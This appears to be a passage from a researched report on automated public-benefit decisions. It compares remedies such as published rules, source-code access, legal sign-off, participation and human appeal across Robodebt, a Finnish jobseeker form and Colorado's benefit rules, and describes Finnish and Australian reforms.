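Averaging ended in late 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that it did not comply with social security law. The government then cancelled the debts and promised to repay the money. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

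### Finland: correct rules behind an unusable form

The Finnish jobseekers who faced repayment demands had used a website that the employment authority had tested only on laptops. The norm got lost when someone chose which devices to test, a decision that probably looked purely technical.

The Chancellor of Justice disagreed, saying that the authority should have considered jobseekers' tendency to use phones when it designed and introduced the site. This extends the constitutional principle of good administration to the layout of a form and the choice of test devices. A developer can turn that principle into a requirement, such as "A claimant can see and complete every compulsory field on a phone."

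Koulu sees the case as an example of the political theorist Langdon Winner's claim that design features which look harmless can hide important social choices. She also mentions the EU's Web Accessibility Directive, which has required public websites to meet technical standards since September 2020. But the directive protects people with disabilities. It doesn't cover people just because they own only a phone, although accessible sites often work better on phones.

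### Five remedies against three failures

The remedies that courts, inquiries and scholars propose would have worked very differently in the three cases.

| Remedy | Colorado | Robodebt | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the encoded rules | Likely to catch it | Would have exposed it, not stopped it | No |
| Open the source code | Likely, with more effort | Little to add | Unlikely |
| Require legal sign-off | Likely to catch it | Only if a refusal is binding | Only if it covers forms |
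| Involve the people affected | Some of the rules | Likely to expose it | Likely to catch it |
| Allow appeal to a human | Case by case | Case by case | Only after the harm |

### Publishing the encoded interpretation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments explain their automated processes in plain language on their websites and make "business rules and algorithms" available to independent experts. Softcoding, which keeps legal parameters outside the program, would make this easier.

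In Colorado, a public list of the rules and their legal sources would probably have been enough to show that the income limit for cancer patients had no legal source. A welfare lawyer could have noticed the blank entry without reading any code, and the programmer might have noticed the problem even sooner, while trying to fill in the source.

Australian experts would have seen what was wrong with Robodebt from one published sentence: "We divide your yearly wages by 26." Critics had worked this out anyway by the end of 2016, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Publishing a rule helps people find an error but does not give them the power to correct it. If Human Services had been required to publish the rule before using it and to answer comments, as American agencies must for their regulations, officials would at least have had to defend averaging wages before they sent out any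 demands.

An agency can publish its interpretation only if somebody has written one. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions an American state agency that claimed its AI system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. That agency could publish the documents the system learned from, but an outsider would still not know how the system interprets them.

### Access to source code and the BOSCO ruling

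Civio's dispute over BOSCO tested whether citizens can demand a program's source code, and two lower courts ruled that they could not. In 2024 the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's national court, held that copyright protected the code. It also relied on a government report about security. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) summarises the report's claim that attackers who studied the code might find an unknown weakness, reach the tax agency's data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

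The Audiencia Nacional also reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool, and that the administration still issued a decision whose lawfulness a court could review. This is a serious argument, since the decision, rather than the code, affects people. But it holds only if refused applicants can tell what to complain about, and BOSCO gave them no reasons.

The Tribunal Supremo reversed the ruling in September 2025. It accepted that publishing code can create risks but found that publication can also reduce them, because agencies take more care with code that others will read and outsiders find weaknesses early. The judges pointed out that Spain had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, even though it also handled sensitive information. They held that the ministry's explanation of how BOSCO works was not enough, because nobody could use it to check that the program's instructions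 match the law.

FSFE (2026), a group that campaigns for free software, calls the judgment a concrete legal precedent. It is one, but it does not give access to the source code of every government program. The judges wrote that transparency may sometimes require such access, and they weighed the interests for a program that decides on a social right and carries fairly limited security risks. A tax office could argue that publishing its fraud checks would show people how to evade them. The judgment alone has also not been enough, since Civio's *Management Report 2025* lists its enforcement as a task for 2026.

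In Colorado, an expert with the source code could have found the invented limits, but finding 900 wrong rules in a state's benefits system would have taken far longer than reading a list of them. The code would still have been useful for checking the list. Robodebt's code would have revealed a division that critics already knew about. In Finland, a programmer might have recognised the faulty layout in the code, but anyone could have found it in a minute by opening the site on a phone.

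### Legal sign-off

Under this remedy, nobody can put a new or changed rule into use until a lawyer has approved it and recorded the provision behind it. It suits the Colorado failure best, because a lawyer looking for the source of the cancer patients' income limit would have found none. But approval can become routine. In the Catala test, five law students vouched for code that contained a planted error. A lawyer should therefore also work out the results for a few invented claimants and compare them with the software's.

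In the Robodebt case, lawyers gave the right answer before the scheme began, but officials could ignore it. To make that harder, the Royal Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, that any legal advice on this question go to cabinet with the proposal, and that the proposal state whether the government's own solicitor agrees. It also recommended that when lawyers leave advice in draft, which is convenient if the advice is unwelcome, the department have it finalised within three months or record why it did not.

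iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the inquiry's recommendations at least in principle, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process are now in place. An official could still deceive ministers, but would now have to make a false statement in a cabinet document, whereas in 2015 leaving something out was enough.

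A lawyer asked to approve the Finnish benefit rules would have found nothing wrong with them. Legal approval would have helped only if it also covered the form and the lawyer had thought to open the form on a phone.

### Participation

A single jobseeker testing the Finnish website on her own phone could have revealed the fault. Koulu therefore recommends measuring usability. An authority could require, for example, that 95% of test users complete the form correctly on the device they normally use. She concedes that such indicators can seem like an attempt to measure what cannot be measured, but argues that they at least force designers to say who they think the users are. Timing also matters because, as Winner observed, design choices are flexible at the start but very hard to change once an organisation has committed itself.

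Consultation might also have exposed the averaging in Robodebt, since advocates for benefit recipients know how irregular casual wages are. The Royal Commission wants the government to consult the main advocacy bodies before it changes the social security system, and Services Australia, which now pays the benefits, to consult its frontline staff as well. In Colorado the result would have depended on who took part. Few claimants could review hundreds of rules, but an organisation for cancer patients would probably have questioned the limit that affected its members.

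Participants can object to a system without having the power to stop it. Amsterdam's Participation Council opposed the Smart Check model, and the city tested it on live applications anyway. Koulu warns that an organisation may invite participants mainly to make its decision look legitimate. A duty to publish the objections and the reasons for rejecting them would make that practice more awkward and give a court or ombudsman a record to review later.

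### Appeal to a human

Appeal is the oldest remedy, and it does not require anyone to have foreseen the error. But Citron doubts that it works well against a computer's decision, because psychological research shows that people strongly tend to defer to automated systems. A hearing officer who assumes that the program is right will ask the claimant to explain why she disagrees with it. In Colorado, a cancer patient with a well-prepared lawyer might have overcome this deference, but the program would still have refused the next patient.

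Robodebt shows the same weakness on a larger scale. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions held that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in a higher forum, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem could not rely on them. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such decisions when they involve significant conclusions of law, and that Services Australia alert senior officials to cases with significant legal issues.

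The person who hears the appeal also needs the power to replace the decision. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer in current Australian assessments can only order a new assessment, and the system then decides again. If the program contains a wrong rule, it will presumably produce the same wrong result.

A Finnish jobseeker could have appealed against the repayment demand only after receiving it, and she may have believed she had just forgotten to fill in a field. A useful appeal system would therefore collect what reviewers learn. If ten people a week say they never saw the same question, somebody should be responsible for checking the form. Reviewers who find a faulty rule should be able to have it suspended.

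### What Finland now requires

Finland has made several of these remedies law. Parliament's constitutional committee had objected that automated decisions lacked a proper legal basis and left it unclear which official was responsible for them. In 2023 Finland amended its Administrative Procedure Act and its act on information management in public administration, and the new provisions took effect that May.

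An authority may now automate a decision only if the case contains nothing that needs individual assessment. It must base the decision on processing rules that a person has written in advance from the applicable law, so it may not use a model that learns its own rules from past cases. The person affected must be able to ask for a review free of charge, and the authority may not automate that review. The authority must state in the decision that it was automated. Before using the system, the authority must also document and test the rules, name those responsible and publish its decision to introduce the system.

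These duties would have made the Colorado failure much less likely. A Finnish official would have had to derive the income limit for cancer patients from a law, and the documentation would have shown that no such law existed. The duties would also have required someone to sign for the averaging in Robodebt, though an official willing to mislead an ombudsman might have signed. They offer less protection against Finland's own failure, since they regulate how an authority decides a case, not how it designs the form that comes before the decision. For protection against a badly designed form, jobseekers still depend mainly on the principle of good administration that the Chancellor applied.

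### How far Australia has got

Australia has no general law of this kind. An automated system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an act, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation. Parliament grants this authority act by act. The Attorney-General's Department (2024) counted 46 such provisions. Some include detailed safeguards and others only permit automation, so a claimant's protection depends on which act covers her benefit.

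The government has been considering a common framework and held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 it assigned the Attorney-General to lead the work, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A spokesperson said in September that consultations were continuing. A narrower duty will take effect first, on 10 December 2026, when the Privacy Act will begin requiring organisations to describe in their privacy policies how computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions.

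Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would make transparency, human oversight and a right to review compulsory across federal agencies, as The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports. The bill would also carry out the inquiry's recommendation for a body to audit automated decisions. An article on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026) says that Robodebt wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, and that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

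Such a law would probably have exposed the averaging. It would have stopped Robodebt only if the auditors could suspend a program or go to court, since the Ombudsman had investigated the scheme and let it continue.

Barlow reports in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns* that a government bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would let computers exercise discretion and make evaluative judgements, apparently for the first time in Australia. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Senate committees check whether bills allow computers to make such decisions and whether a program might apply fixed criteria to cases that an official should judge on their merits. Finland's 2023 rules would not let an authority automate such decisions, because the decisions require individual assessment.
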